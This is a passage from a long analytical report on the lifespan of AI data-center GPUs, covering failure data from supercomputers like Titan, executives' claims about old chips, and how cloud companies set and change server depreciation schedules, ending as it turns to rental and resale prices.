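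The survival estimates have two opposing biases. Min and colleagues and *SSH-Net* treat a GPU's first serious error as the end of its life, but some GPUs kept working after one, so the estimates understate physical survival. Nvidia's model identified the GPUs most likely to fail, and the laboratory removed many of them before they did. The remaining GPUs were therefore more reliable than average, so a simple Kaplan–Meier curve overstates survival. Separate curves for each cage reduce this second bias, because GPUs in the same cage had similar exposure to heat, but they don't remove it.

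Sources also disagree about how the positions are arranged within a cage. Goedecke says GPUs at positions 2 and 3 survived well because they were closest to the cold air at the bottom. Min and colleagues also find that GPUs at position 3 lasted longest, but they place positions 2 and 3 above positions 0 and 1. If they are right, some other difference in airflow must explain the result, since rising heat would have made the lower GPUs last longer.

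### Summit, Jean Zay and cloud machines

Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, Summit, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs and ran from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no evidence that the laboratory had to buy a second set, so it probably didn't replace them all, but an outsider could easily miss steady losses. If 3% of the GPUs had failed every year, the laboratory would have needed roughly 5,000 replacements over six years, which it could have taken from spares without a public announcement. Summit's record supports a service life of six years for the machine as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence of the share of GPUs that lasted that long.

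*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) describes how IDRIS, the French national computing center that runs the Jean Zay supercomputer, uses its GPUs. They do intensive work for five to six years and are in use 85% to 94% of that time, whereas Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time. The center then moves its GPUs to less demanding work for several more years.

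Léobet and colleagues do not report how many GPUs failed. They spread the emissions from manufacturing the computers over an assumed life of ten years. But Jean Zay opened only in 2019, and the H100s in the study arrived in 2024, so the last part of those ten years is still only a plan. This assumption affects their result in the same way that an accounting life affects profit. Spreading the same emissions over five years would raise the yearly footprint of the H100 section from about 418 to 492 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or by 18%.

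Cloud companies also provide evidence of how long fleets last, because they announce when they will stop renting out a type of machine. Microsoft withdrew the K80 and P100 machines on its Azure cloud in 2023 and its main V100 machines in 2025. Nvidia had launched these chips in 2014, 2016 and 2017 respectively, so the withdrawals came about nine, seven and eight years after launch. Azure began renting out each type roughly one to two years after its launch, so the chips were in service for at most about six to seven and a half years, and any machines that Microsoft added later were in service for less time.

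The dates show that some chips of each type were still working when Microsoft withdrew them, but not how many had already failed or whether failures influenced the decision. A cloud company may retire working chips because it wants the space and electricity for newer ones, or because a small, aging group of machines no longer justifies the spare parts, software updates and trained staff it needs. In either case, the retirement date is better evidence of the chips' economic life with that owner than of their physical life.

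Titan's shutdown was a retirement of this kind. Summit offered about five times as much peak computing power per GPU, and Goedecke argues that Titan could have kept running but the money and maintenance effort were better spent on newer hardware. Some of Titan's GPUs therefore left service because they had failed, others because the laboratory expected them to fail, and the rest because the whole system was shut down. Most public accounts of a fleet's age give only the date of that final shutdown.

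### From Titan to today's accelerators

Newer chips will probably have shorter physical lives than Titan's. Heat was the main factor in Titan's failures, and newer chips use much more power. Nvidia rated Titan's K20X at 235 watts, while an H100 can draw up to 700. Large AI training jobs also keep their GPUs under heavy load for weeks. The laboratory had to make sure that 90% of Titan's computing hours were used, but some jobs ran only on the ordinary processors and left the GPUs idle. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* warns that Titan's hardware differs substantially from that of today's large AI data centers.

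But a chip that uses more power need not run hotter, and so wear faster, if the cooling system removes the heat quickly enough. On Titan, the cooling air passed over other GPUs before it reached the top cage. Jean Zay's H100s are cooled by water that enters at 30°C and leaves at 36°C, and Nvidia's newest racks are also liquid-cooled. Liquid cooling should reduce the differences between positions that mattered so much on Titan, although its pumps, hoses and seals can also fail.

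Titan's worst failures also came from one faulty component, a resistor. The cards that replaced the defective ones failed far less often, though they were also younger. One could reasonably conclude that Titan's fourth year is not evidence about GPUs with sound resistors, and that the long service of Summit and Jean Zay is a better guide. Six-year-old A100s on the rental market support this conclusion, though they don't show how many other A100s have failed.

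That argument is convincing about the average chip but less so about risk. Nobody knew in 2014 that Titan's cards had a faulty part, and two years of excellent data had not revealed it. A newer product could have a different hidden defect. Every card of a given design may share that defect, so owning more of them offers no protection, whereas independent failures average out over a large fleet. Spare parts could also be a problem again, because Nvidia now releases a new family about every two years and may have moved on to another by the time a defect appears. Owners of a popular chip would at least have a larger secondhand market than Oak Ridge had.

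It is too early to know how long H100 fleets will last. H100s that customers were renting in the summer of 2023 will not reach three and a half years, the age at which Titan's failures peaked, until early 2027.

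## What operators, vendors and insiders say

No H100 fleet is old enough yet for a study like the one on Titan, so much of the public dispute relies on statements by people who run, sell or finance AI chips. The most widely repeated statement comes from an unnamed source.

### The unnamed Google architect

In October 2024 Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor on X, posted a screenshot of remarks by a "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Goedecke quotes the architect on GPUs that run at constantly high utilization for a year or two: "I think the lifespan will be three years at most." According to Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, the architect assumed a utilization of 60% to 70% and thought that less heavily used GPUs could last five years. None of the reports on the screenshot mentions a failure count, a fleet size or a chip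 model. It is also unclear whether the 60% to 70% refers to the share of time a GPU is busy or the share of its peak computing speed.

Tom's Hardware brought the claim to a much larger audience. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov wrote that a GPU at this utilization typically survives for one to two years, or three at most. The "one to two years" may be a misreading, because in the wording Goedecke quotes, "a year or two" is how long the chip is used heavily, and the only lifespan given is three years. Shilov said he could not verify who the architect was, but he found the claim plausible because modern GPUs give off 700 watts of heat or more. He also calculated a failure rate of about 9% a year from Meta's Llama 3 paper. That is far too low to imply a three-year limit, though he expected failures to become more common after the first year.

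Some details changed as others repeated the claim. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) called the generative-AI architect a "general architect." BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* mentions that the source is anonymous, but its title presents the short lifespan as fact. Goedecke has also seen a version in which GPUs last one to two years, and up to three under optimal conditions. This reverses the original claim, in which three years was the limit under heavy use.

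The architect may not have been in a position to know, since people who design AI systems don't necessarily see repair records. Goedecke found that some of Tech Fund's similar screenshots came from Tegus, a company that pays insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. If this one did too, the architect was probably a real Google employee, but one with a reason to sound confident even when guessing. The architect seems to have meant physical life, since the estimate depends on how hard the chip works. But Jon Peddie, a graphics industry analyst, told Network World that switching a chip on and off does more damage than running it steadily, because temperature changes strain its connections.

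A Google spokesperson told Network World that the comments were inaccurate and that Google's experience with Nvidia GPUs was "consistent with industry standards." Google rents out Nvidia GPUs, so it has an interest in defending them, and it gave no figure either. Still, an unknown person's estimate, given without data, can't outweigh the failure records from Meta, Delta and Titan.

Other experts who mention three years often mean a chip's economic life or the years it spends on training, so their estimates don't independently support the architect's. In *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (CNN, December 2025), several told Duffy that AI chips can train large language models for 18 months to three years and then do lighter work for several more. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, estimated 18 to 24 months of training and around five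 more years of inference, or about seven years in all. He also said that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. At that rate, a little over half would last the seven years. Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University expected chips to break down after five to ten years but put their economic life at three to five. Fortune's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (2026) also uses three years for the time until the hardware is worthless, which is a claim about value, not wear.

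### Google's old TPUs and survivorship bias

Amin Vahdat, who oversees AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, said at an event held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs had "100 percent utilization." The firm published an edited transcript as *Surviving the AI Sprint*. Asked about the spending cycle, Vahdat cited the old TPUs to show how far demand exceeded supply. He said everyone would prefer the latest generation, but "they'll take whatever they can get."

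Vahdat could know this firsthand, because Google designs its TPUs and runs them in its own data centers. He also had an interest in describing demand as strong, since Google sells computing power and has to justify its spending to investors. His statement is mainly about economic life, because it shows that Google still found it worthwhile to run these chips after seven or eight years, even though Vahdat said in the same answer that the company was short of power and land. A company short of power would probably replace its least efficient chips first, so perhaps Google could not get enough new ones.

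The statement also shows that some TPUs can physically last eight years, but not how many do. If Google had installed 10,000 TPUs eight years ago, utilization would be 100% whether 2,000 or 9,500 of them still worked, as long as all the working ones were busy. Judging the whole group by the TPUs that lasted would be survivorship bias. Oak Ridge could have truthfully said in 2018 that thousands of Titan's original GPUs were still in use after five years, even though it had replaced half of the originals.

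Survivorship bias also affects which companies speak up. An operator that had lost most of its old chips would have little reason to mention them at a conference. Correcting for this would require knowing how many chips of each age a company bought, how many it removed and why. Hardly anyone volunteers such numbers. One exception is a comment on the forum Hacker News, which Goedecke cites, from someone whose academic GPU cluster had lasted six years with less than 20% failing, or less than 4% a year. This claim is no easier to verify than the Google architect's, but it includes the share of the cluster that failed.

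### AWS's A100 servers

Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, spoke at the Cisco AI Summit on February 3, 2026. He said that AWS was completely sold out of A100 servers and had never retired one, as gentic.news' *AWS Never Retired an A100 Server, CEO Says Amid Chip Shortage* (2026) quotes him. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) adds an important exception, which is that he was not counting servers that failed. Both reports are largely AI-generated, but the analyst firm Constellation Research has the same exception in *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer*. (It also writes that AWS has never sold out of A100 servers, presumably by mistake.)

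With this exception, Garman's claim means only that AWS had not switched off any A100 server that still worked. It would be true whether AWS had lost 2% of its A100 servers or 30%. AWS could also have kept servers running by replacing individual GPUs, and Goedecke suggests it might have a stock of unused A100s to swap in.

The servers were also not very old. The first A100s shipped in May 2020, so none had been running for six years when Garman spoke. Nvidia made the chip until 2024, according to Goedecke, so some of AWS's servers may have been only about two years old. Garman said in the same talk that servers last five to six years. If so, AWS would have had few A100 servers to retire yet. But if their economic life were only three years, AWS would probably have retired some of the oldest by then. His claim is therefore decent evidence against a three-year economic life during a shortage.

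Garman runs the company that owns the servers, so he could know whether it had retired any. He also benefits if customers and investors believe that old servers keep earning money. He gave two reasons why they do. The first is that demand exceeds supply, which could change. The second is that newer chips give up some numerical precision to run AI models faster, and some customers who run scientific calculations told him they could not move to Blackwell for that reason. Their demand could continue after the shortage ends, although Garman didn't say how large it was.

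### Nvidia's changing message

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, made a similar claim in November 2025 on NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). She said that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization thanks to CUDA, the company's software for programming its GPUs. The first A100s had shipped five and a half years earlier, so she was rounding up. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and hears from its largest customers, but those customers run most of the chips. Kress did not say where her information came from and, like Vahdat, gave no survival rate.

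Kress was also making a sales argument. She said most accelerators without CUDA became obsolete within a few years, so Nvidia's chips were cheaper to own in the long run. Google's old TPUs, which don't run CUDA, are a counterexample. She is right that better software can lengthen a chip's economic life by letting it do more work per hour, though it can't repair a worn-out chip.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described older chips in very different ways. In March 2025, at Nvidia's GTC conference, he said that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, you "couldn't give Hoppers away." In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that rental prices were rising even for GPUs two generations old, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang talks AI's insatiable appetite for GPUs*. By May he was comparing GPUs Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier to good wine, except that they gained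 value faster, UNIAN reports. In October 2026 he said that a supposed four-year life might really be eight years or more. His reasons, according to ITHome's *英伟达黄仁勋：GPU 寿命可达 8 年以上，AI 正在改写硬件折旧规则*, were that Nvidia keeps improving the software and that an owner can easily find another customer because so many companies can use its chips.

All of these remarks concern economic life, and the shortage explains part of the change. Huang's joke about Hopper was an exaggeration even in 2025. Nvidia sold about $2 billion of Hopper products in the quarter it reported that November. This was only 4% of its data-center revenue, so most spending had moved to newer chips, but buyers were still spending a lot on the old ones.

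Nvidia's needs had also changed. In March 2025 Huang wanted customers to upgrade to Blackwell. By October 2026 he also wanted lenders to accept GPUs as collateral, and chips that last longer are better collateral. In August 2026, Nvidia had signed a preliminary agreement with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, on a platform meant to bring in more than $500 billion for computing equipment over time, according to Yesky's *黄仁勋认为GPU折旧周期实际更长？*. Huang also confirmed that Nvidia guarantees the resale value of chips in some financing deals, which lowers borrowing costs for neoclouds.

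These guarantees give Nvidia another reason to talk up old chips, but they also make Huang's claim somewhat more credible, because Nvidia would lose money if resale prices fell far enough. How much more credible depends on the prices and dates in the guarantees. A guarantee that expires after four years would cost Nvidia nothing if the chips became worthless in the fifth year.

Huang's eight-year figure for current chips is a forecast, since the oldest A100s were only about six years old when he spoke. Yesky reports that Huang also expects seven to eight years from Rubin, which had just begun to ship.

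### What the buyers say

Mark Zuckerberg said on John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint* on October 12, 2026, that "the value of even an H100" had risen since the previous year, as Feeley quotes him, and he gave the continuing shortage of computing power as the reason. He was explaining why Meta prefers owning data centers to renting from cloud companies.

Zuckerberg could know what Meta earns from its H100s and what others would charge it for similar capacity, but he did not say whether by "value" he meant one of these or the resale price. In any of these senses, the H100 could be worth more than a year earlier and still much less than Meta paid for it. His remark is evidence that the chip's economic life had not ended after about three years, but it does not show how many of Meta's H100s had failed, since a shortage can raise the value of each working chip even while others break.

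He also had a reason to reassure investors. In July, *Meta money grab is a plea to investors* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that Meta's shares had fallen 14% that year as shareholders questioned its planned spending of $135 billion. The shares rose 9% on news that Meta would sell spare computing capacity. A company with such plans benefits if people believe its older chips are becoming more valuable.

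Elon Musk, another large buyer of Nvidia chips, has also said that H100s rent for more than they did when they were newer. According to ITHome, he argued that computing power gains value as AI models improve, because each watt then produces more useful intelligence. That may explain why rents rise for all chips, but it doesn't show that old ones will last. Where power is scarce, better models also increase the value lost by running an H100 instead of a newer chip that does more with each watt.

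Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal. A year earlier, Duffy reports, he said that Microsoft was spacing out its purchases so that its chips would not all become obsolete at the same time. The two statements are compatible, but the earlier one describes how Microsoft buys chips, and it suggests that the company takes the risk of a short economic life seriously.

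Duffy reports that in November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said OpenAI's place at the frontier depended on whether the most advanced chips last only three years or more than five. She suggested that if the chips proved short-lived, OpenAI might need the US government to back the debt it was taking on for infrastructure. OpenAI quickly said it was not seeking such a guarantee.

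## What companies assume in their accounts

Executives can praise old chips without saying how many years they will last, but in its accounts a company has to estimate that number, support it with evidence, and report a different profit if it changes the estimate. The sums involved are large. Singh, in *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*, puts the property and equipment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $1.46 trillion at the end of June 2026, up 48% in a year. That total includes land, offices and warehouses as well as servers.

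### How a change of estimate works

A company's plans for its servers affect both their accounting life and the resale price it can expect. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, points out that a company depreciates only the cost minus that price. If a company buys $12 billion of servers and expects to run them for six years, until they are worthless, it charges $2 billion a year. If another company buys the same servers but plans to sell them for $6 billion after three years, it spreads the other $6 billion over those three years and also charges $2 billion a year. Different accounting lives can therefore produce the same annual expense, which is one reason Cooper doesn't regard different lives for similar equipment as evidence that somebody is manipulating profits.

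A change of estimate affects only the current and future periods. Suppose the company with the six-year schedule decides after two years that its servers will last only four years in total. It has charged $4 billion, which leaves a book value of $8 billion. It must charge that $8 billion over two years instead of four, so the annual expense rises from $2 billion to $4 billion.

| Year | Six years throughout | Four years throughout | Cut from six to four after year 2 |
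|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| 5 | $2 billion | – | – |
| 6 | $2 billion | – | – |

With hindsight, the company should have charged $3 billion in depreciation in each of the first two years, so it overstated its pre-tax profit by $1 billion a year. It charges the missing expense in years three and four rather than correcting the earlier accounts, so an investor who looks only at those later years would think the servers cost more than they do.

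The same mechanism exaggerates the gain from a longer life. In the earlier example of a $30,000 accelerator, extending its life from four years to six cut the annual charge to $3,750, compared with $5,000 under a six-year schedule from the start. The effect on profit a company reports for the year of a change can therefore be much larger than the lasting effect.

Cooper thinks managers have good reason to choose realistic useful lives. If they choose lives that are too long, the company will later have to raise its depreciation or record a loss when it retires equipment early, and explain this to investors. But this pressure takes longer to work when a company is growing fast. Suppose a company depreciates its servers over six years but they last only four. Each year its depreciation is too low by one-twelfth of the cost of the servers in use, and when it retires a server it writes off the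 remaining third of the cost. If it buys $1 billion of servers every year, the two amounts cancel out at $333 million each. If its purchases double every year, from $1 billion to $8 billion, then in the fourth year its depreciation is $1.25 billion too low but it writes off only $333 million, so its profit is about $0.9 billion too high.

### The impairment test

A fall in a chip's market price doesn't by itself force its owner to write it down. US rules require an impairment test when there are signs that a company may not recover the book value of its equipment, such as a sharp drop in prices or a plan to retire the equipment early. The company estimates the cash the equipment will bring in over its remaining use, minus the cost of running it. It writes the equipment down only if this total is less than the book value, and the new value is the equipment's fair value, roughly what a buyer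 would pay.

A modest change in a company's forecast can determine whether it records a large loss or none. The $12 billion of servers in the earlier example have a book value of $8 billion after two years. If they would now sell for $5 billion, but the company expects them to bring in $9 billion over the next four years, it keeps them in its accounts at $8 billion. If it expects only $7 billion, it writes them down to $5 billion and records a loss of $3 billion.

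The test is also lenient because the company doesn't discount future cash. It counts a dollar expected in four years as a full dollar, although an investor would pay less for it today. Companies also test equipment in groups, where each group is the smallest set of assets whose cash flows are largely independent of the rest. Old GPUs that share data centers and customers with newer, more profitable ones can pass as part of the group even if they would fail on their own. The absence of impairment charges is therefore weak evidence that old chips have kept their value.

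Companies may also record losses on servers as depreciation rather than impairment. Amazon recorded about $1.1 billion of impairments in 2022, mainly on physical stores. When it decided in 2024 to retire some servers early, it recorded the cost as extra depreciation.

### Schedules since 2020

In 2017 the three largest cloud companies depreciated their servers over three or four years, and by 2024 all three used six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), by theCUBE Research. Most of the changes in the table below come from company filings. Hudson Labs quotes the relevant passages for Amazon and Meta in *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The figures for Microsoft and Alphabet come from Microsoft's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) and an Alphabet earnings release. Data Center Dynamics'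 *Google increases server life to six years, will save billions of dollars* (2023) reports Meta's 2023 change. Cooper is the source for Oracle, and theCUBE Research for the neoclouds and Amazon's 2020 change. A dash means these sources don't give the item.

| Company | Effective | Accounting life | Stated reason | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | Servers from 3 to 4 years | Servers stayed useful for longer | – |
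| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5, networking from 5 to 6 | Better hardware, software and data center designs | Depreciation −$3.6 billion; net result +$2.8 billion |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 | – | Depreciation −$3.2 billion; net income +$2.5 billion |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking from 6 to 5 | Faster technology development, especially in AI | Depreciation +$1.4 billion; net income −$1.0 billion |
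| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers from 4 to 6, some networking from 5 to 6 | An assessment of useful lives | Depreciation −$3.9 billion; net income +$3.0 billion |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and networking from 4 to 6 | More efficient operation through software; advances in technology | Operating income +$3.7 billion; net income +$3.0 billion |
| Meta | 2023 | Servers to 5 | – | – |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network assets to 5.5 | An assessment of useful lives | Depreciation −$2.9 billion; net income +$2.6 billion |
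| Oracle | – | Lengthened, now within the usual 5 to 6 | – | – |
| CoreWeave | – | 6 | – | – |
| Lambda | – | 5 | – | – |
| Nebius | – | 4 | – | – |

The profit effects are not fully comparable. Microsoft and Meta counted only the equipment they already owned when the change took effect, while Amazon also counted equipment it bought during the year. Alphabet first expected the change to cut depreciation by $3.4 billion on equipment in service at the end of 2022. It later reported $3.9 billion, probably because that figure included servers bought during 2023.

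Microsoft's change to longer asset lives accounted for $3.7 billion, or 72%, of the $5.1 billion rise in its operating income in the fiscal year to June 2023. Microsoft also took a $1.2 billion charge that year for layoffs, hardware changes and leases. Without that charge, the share would have been 59%. The gross margin of its cloud business rose by two percentage points to 72%, but would have fallen slightly without the accounting change.

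Companies give brief reasons for changing their estimates of how long servers last, and they can cite technical progress for a change in either direction. Microsoft cited advances in technology when it lengthened its estimate, and Amazon cited the pace of technology development when it shortened the estimate for some of its servers. Both reasons can be valid, because progress can benefit old servers and also produce new ones that compete with them, but neither company explained how it weighed these effects.

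Most of the extensions also came before the boom in AI spending, as theCUBE Research points out. Microsoft finished its assessment in July 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, and Alphabet finished its own in January 2023, so their evidence must have come mostly from ordinary servers. The companies didn't originally choose the six-year schedule with large fleets of GPUs in mind, though it may still suit GPUs.

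Neoclouds' equipment is mostly GPUs, so their accounts don't have this ambiguity, but they assume different useful lives. CoreWeave depreciates its equipment over six years, Lambda over five and Nebius over four. On $12 billion of equipment with no resale value, the annual charge would be $2 billion for CoreWeave, $2.4 billion for Lambda and $3 billion for Nebius. An investor who didn't adjust for this would think CoreWeave was more profitable than Nebius even if their chips earned the same. theCUBE Research expects the large clouds to move to about five years eventually, because Nvidia now releases new designs faster.

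### Amazon's reversal

Amazon changed its estimate four times between January 2020 and January 2025, and it is the only large cloud company in the table that shortened it. Its 2022 extension from four to five years reduced its net loss that year by $2.8 billion. The 2024 extension to six years added $0.23 to earnings per share.

The saving from the 2024 change was already shrinking during that year. The change lowered Amazon's depreciation by $897 million in the first quarter, but by only $760 million in the third. A decline would be expected because some older servers would have been fully depreciated during 2024 on the five-year schedule, but still had a year of depreciation left on the six-year schedule.

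Amazon completed a new study of its servers and networking equipment in the last quarter of 2024. According to its *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*, the company shortened the assumed useful life of some of this equipment back to five years from January 1, 2025, and expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion. It also decided to retire some equipment early, recording about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the fourth quarter of 2024 and expecting another $0.6 billion in 2025. It attributed both decisions to the faster development of technology, particularly in AI.

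Accelerated depreciation is a change of estimate that spreads an asset's remaining book value over a shorter period. If a server has a book value of $10,000 and four years left on its schedule, its owner charges $2,500 a year. If the owner decides to switch the server off in six months, the whole $10,000 has to be charged by then.

The successive changes could make the annual depreciation on a single server fall and then rise again. Suppose Amazon put a $30,000 server into service in January 2021 and expected no resale value. It would have charged $7,500 in 2021, $5,625 in each of the next two years and $3,750 in 2024. If the server then belonged to the subset whose assumed life went back to five years, Amazon would have charged the remaining $7,500 in 2025, twice as much as the year before, although the server was doing the same work.

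Amazon's early retirements are the best evidence in any of these filings about how long equipment stays useful. Amazon concluded that the economic life of those servers was ending sooner than its schedule had assumed. But it didn't disclose how many servers it retired, how old they were or whether they contained GPUs. They were presumably not A100 servers, since Garman later claimed that AWS had never retired a working one. The retired equipment could have included older GPUs, ordinary servers or networking equipment.

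The shorter life cost Amazon $1.4 billion in 2025, twice the $0.7 billion it had forecast. The forecast covered only equipment Amazon already owned, and the company kept buying more of the same kind. Hudson Labs' figures show that the extra depreciation grew from $217 million in the first quarter to $392 million in the third, which leaves about $510 million of the year's total for the fourth.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the subset's size. Depreciating equipment over five years instead of six adds one-thirtieth of its cost to the annual charge. If Amazon bought the new equipment evenly through the year, it depreciated it for six months on average, so the extra $0.7 billion corresponds to about $42 billion of new equipment on the five-year schedule ($0.7 billion × 30 × 2). The total cost of Amazon's servers and networking equipment grew by $59 billion in 2025, net of retirements.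 The subset therefore seems to include a large part of what Amazon now buys, which would make sense if it consists mainly of AI servers.

Also on January 1, 2025, Amazon lengthened the accounting life of certain heavy equipment from ten to thirteen years. It expected this change to add $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025, and the shorter server lives and early retirements to reduce it by $1.3 billion. Most of the cost fell on AWS, while the benefit went to the retail business.

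Even at AWS, new purchases affect depreciation expense much more than the choice between a five-year and a six-year schedule. Depreciation and amortization rose by $1.55 billion between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and the shorter schedule accounts for at most $217 million of that. By the first quarter of 2026, the expense had reached $7.3 billion, or 19% of AWS's sales, up from 11% two years earlier. AWS's operating margin was still just under 38% in both quarters.

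### Meta's move in the other direction

Meta lengthened its estimate in the same month that Amazon shortened part of its own. Meta (2025) told investors that it would depreciate certain servers and network assets over 5.5 years, which it expected to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The change ultimately raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, which was about 4% of Meta's profit for the year.

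Much of this gain is probably temporary. Meta's servers and network assets had cost $68.4 billion by the end of 2024. Depreciating equipment over 5.5 years from the start, instead of five, lowers the annual charge by 1.8% of the equipment's cost, or about $1.2 billion for these assets. The reported saving was more than twice as large, partly because Meta spread the remaining book value of older servers over more years. Some servers may also have been on a four-year schedule before the change, since Meta's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 give a range of four to five years.

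Some critics cite the contrast between Amazon and Meta as proof that managers can pick whatever life suits their earnings. Cooper disagrees because the two companies may plan to use their servers differently. AWS's customers choose which type of server to rent, while Meta assigns its own work and can give older chips less demanding jobs. That could justify a longer life at Meta, although a company with many kinds of customers may also find more uses for old servers.

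The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because the companies' opposite changes brought their estimates closer together. Before January 2025, Amazon used six years for its servers and Meta used at most five. Afterwards, Amazon used five or six years and Meta used 5.5.

### Changes since 2025

The latest annual reports show little change in the useful lives companies assume for servers. Amazon (2026) lists five to six years for servers and networking equipment at the end of 2025. Microsoft's range was two to six years in the fiscal year to June 2026, unchanged from the previous two years, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

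On its July 29, 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the accounting life of its data center and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, starting with the fiscal year that began that month. The change does not apply to servers, and since a data center building can outlast several sets of them, its accounting life doesn't indicate how long a GPU lasts.

Microsoft expects the extension to raise its operating income very little in the first year. The main effect is on capital expenditures, because the extension changes how the company classifies leases. Under US rules, a lease that covers most of an asset's remaining economic life is generally a finance lease, which companies account for much like a purchase. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life. More of Microsoft's future data center leases will therefore be operating leases,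 which it doesn't count as capital expenditures. The company lowered its calendar 2026 forecast for capital expenditures to about $175 billion for this reason alone and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

### What the filings leave out

None of these schedules is specifically for GPUs. Amazon reports servers and networking equipment as a single item, which had cost $172.5 billion by the end of 2025. If Amazon were still depreciating all of it, the annual charge would be $34.5 billion on a five-year schedule and $28.8 billion on a six-year one, but outsiders don't know how much of the equipment is on each schedule. Meta (2026) also reports servers and networking equipment together, with a total of $98.0 billion. Microsoft's range of two to six years is even less informative, because a reader can't tell which equipment gets which lifespan.

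Amazon's total also includes equipment that it has fully depreciated but still owns. Its filing doesn't separate this equipment from the rest, though the amount would be useful to know, particularly by age and type. A company still using many fully depreciated GPUs would have good evidence that its schedule is not too long, while one that retires most of its GPUs before their book value reaches zero would have evidence that its schedule is too long.

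Cooper regards the lack of detail as part of a larger problem. International accounting rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, so an airline depreciates an aircraft's frame separately from its other major parts. US rules allow this but don't require it. Using one life for the whole asset can misstate the yearly charge even if the average life is right. Suppose a $400,000 server contains $300,000 of GPUs that last four years and $100,000 of other parts that last eight. If the owner depreciates them separately, it charges $87,500 a year for four years and $12,500 a year for the next four. If it instead depreciates the whole server over five years, the average life weighted by cost, it charges $80,000 a year, which is almost 9% too low in the first four years.

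Today's depreciation also leaves out much of the equipment companies have already paid for. At the end of 2025, Amazon had $71.7 billion of construction in progress, meaning assets not yet in service, and Meta had $50.5 billion. Both figures had grown by more than half in a year. Some of this money went into buildings rather than servers, but the depreciable part will all become an expense in later years. Investors who judge the burden of depreciation from current profits will therefore underestimate it while spending keeps rising, whatever useful life the company has chosen.

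Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle don't show depreciation as a separate line on their income statements, as Jonathan Weil points out in a Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint. They spread it across items such as cost of revenue and research and development. Alphabet and Oracle give depreciation its own line on the cash-flow statement, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft disclose it in footnotes. Microsoft's cash-flow statement for the year to June 2026 lists $38.5 billion for "Depreciation, amortization, and other" (Microsoft, 2026), but this isn't a measure of what the company's servers cost it, because it includes other items such as amortization, which spreads the cost of intangible assets like acquired patents. Readers can't tell from these disclosures how much depreciation is in each line of the income statement.

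Weil contrasts this with two US railroad companies, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, which list depreciation as a separate operating expense. This difference mattered less when technology companies owned relatively little equipment. In 2025 the five companies reported $146 billion of depreciation and amortization, including $104 billion of depreciation, and analysts expect the total to reach $394 billion in 2029. They expect Oracle's depreciation to rise from 7% of revenue in fiscal 2025 to 18% in fiscal 2029. Morgan Stanley analysts complained in January 2026 that most forecasts of these companies' earnings don't adequately reflect the effect of rising depreciation.

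A US accounting standard approved in 2024 will make some of this visible by requiring companies to state in a note how much depreciation each main expense line contains, along with other costs such as employee pay. They won't have to separate GPUs from other servers or disclose which accounting life they use for each. The standard applies to annual reports for fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2026, and to quarterly reports in fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2027. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, whose fiscal years match the calendar year, must first comply in their annual reports for 2027, which come out in early 2028. Microsoft's first such report will cover the year to June 2028.

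## What rental and resale prices show

Rental and resale prices show what others will pay for a chip, whereas a depreciation schedule reflects a manager's forecast. Several firms now publish prices for H100s and A100s. Critics cited the fall in H100 rental prices up to late 2025, and defenders cite the rise since then.

### Three prices

On-demand rent is the hourly price of a chip that the customer can stop renting at any time. It shows what the chip earns now, but little about what it will earn next year. It also reacts slowly to demand, because providers usually post a fixed price and leave it unchanged for long periods, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. When demand rises, the chips sell out before the price changes.

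A one-year contract fixes the rent for twelve months, so the rent also reflects what both sides expect the chip to earn over that time. The parties negotiate the contract privately, and the customer typically prepays about 25%. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year rent the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because smaller customers compete for these contracts with large ones that need extra capacity.

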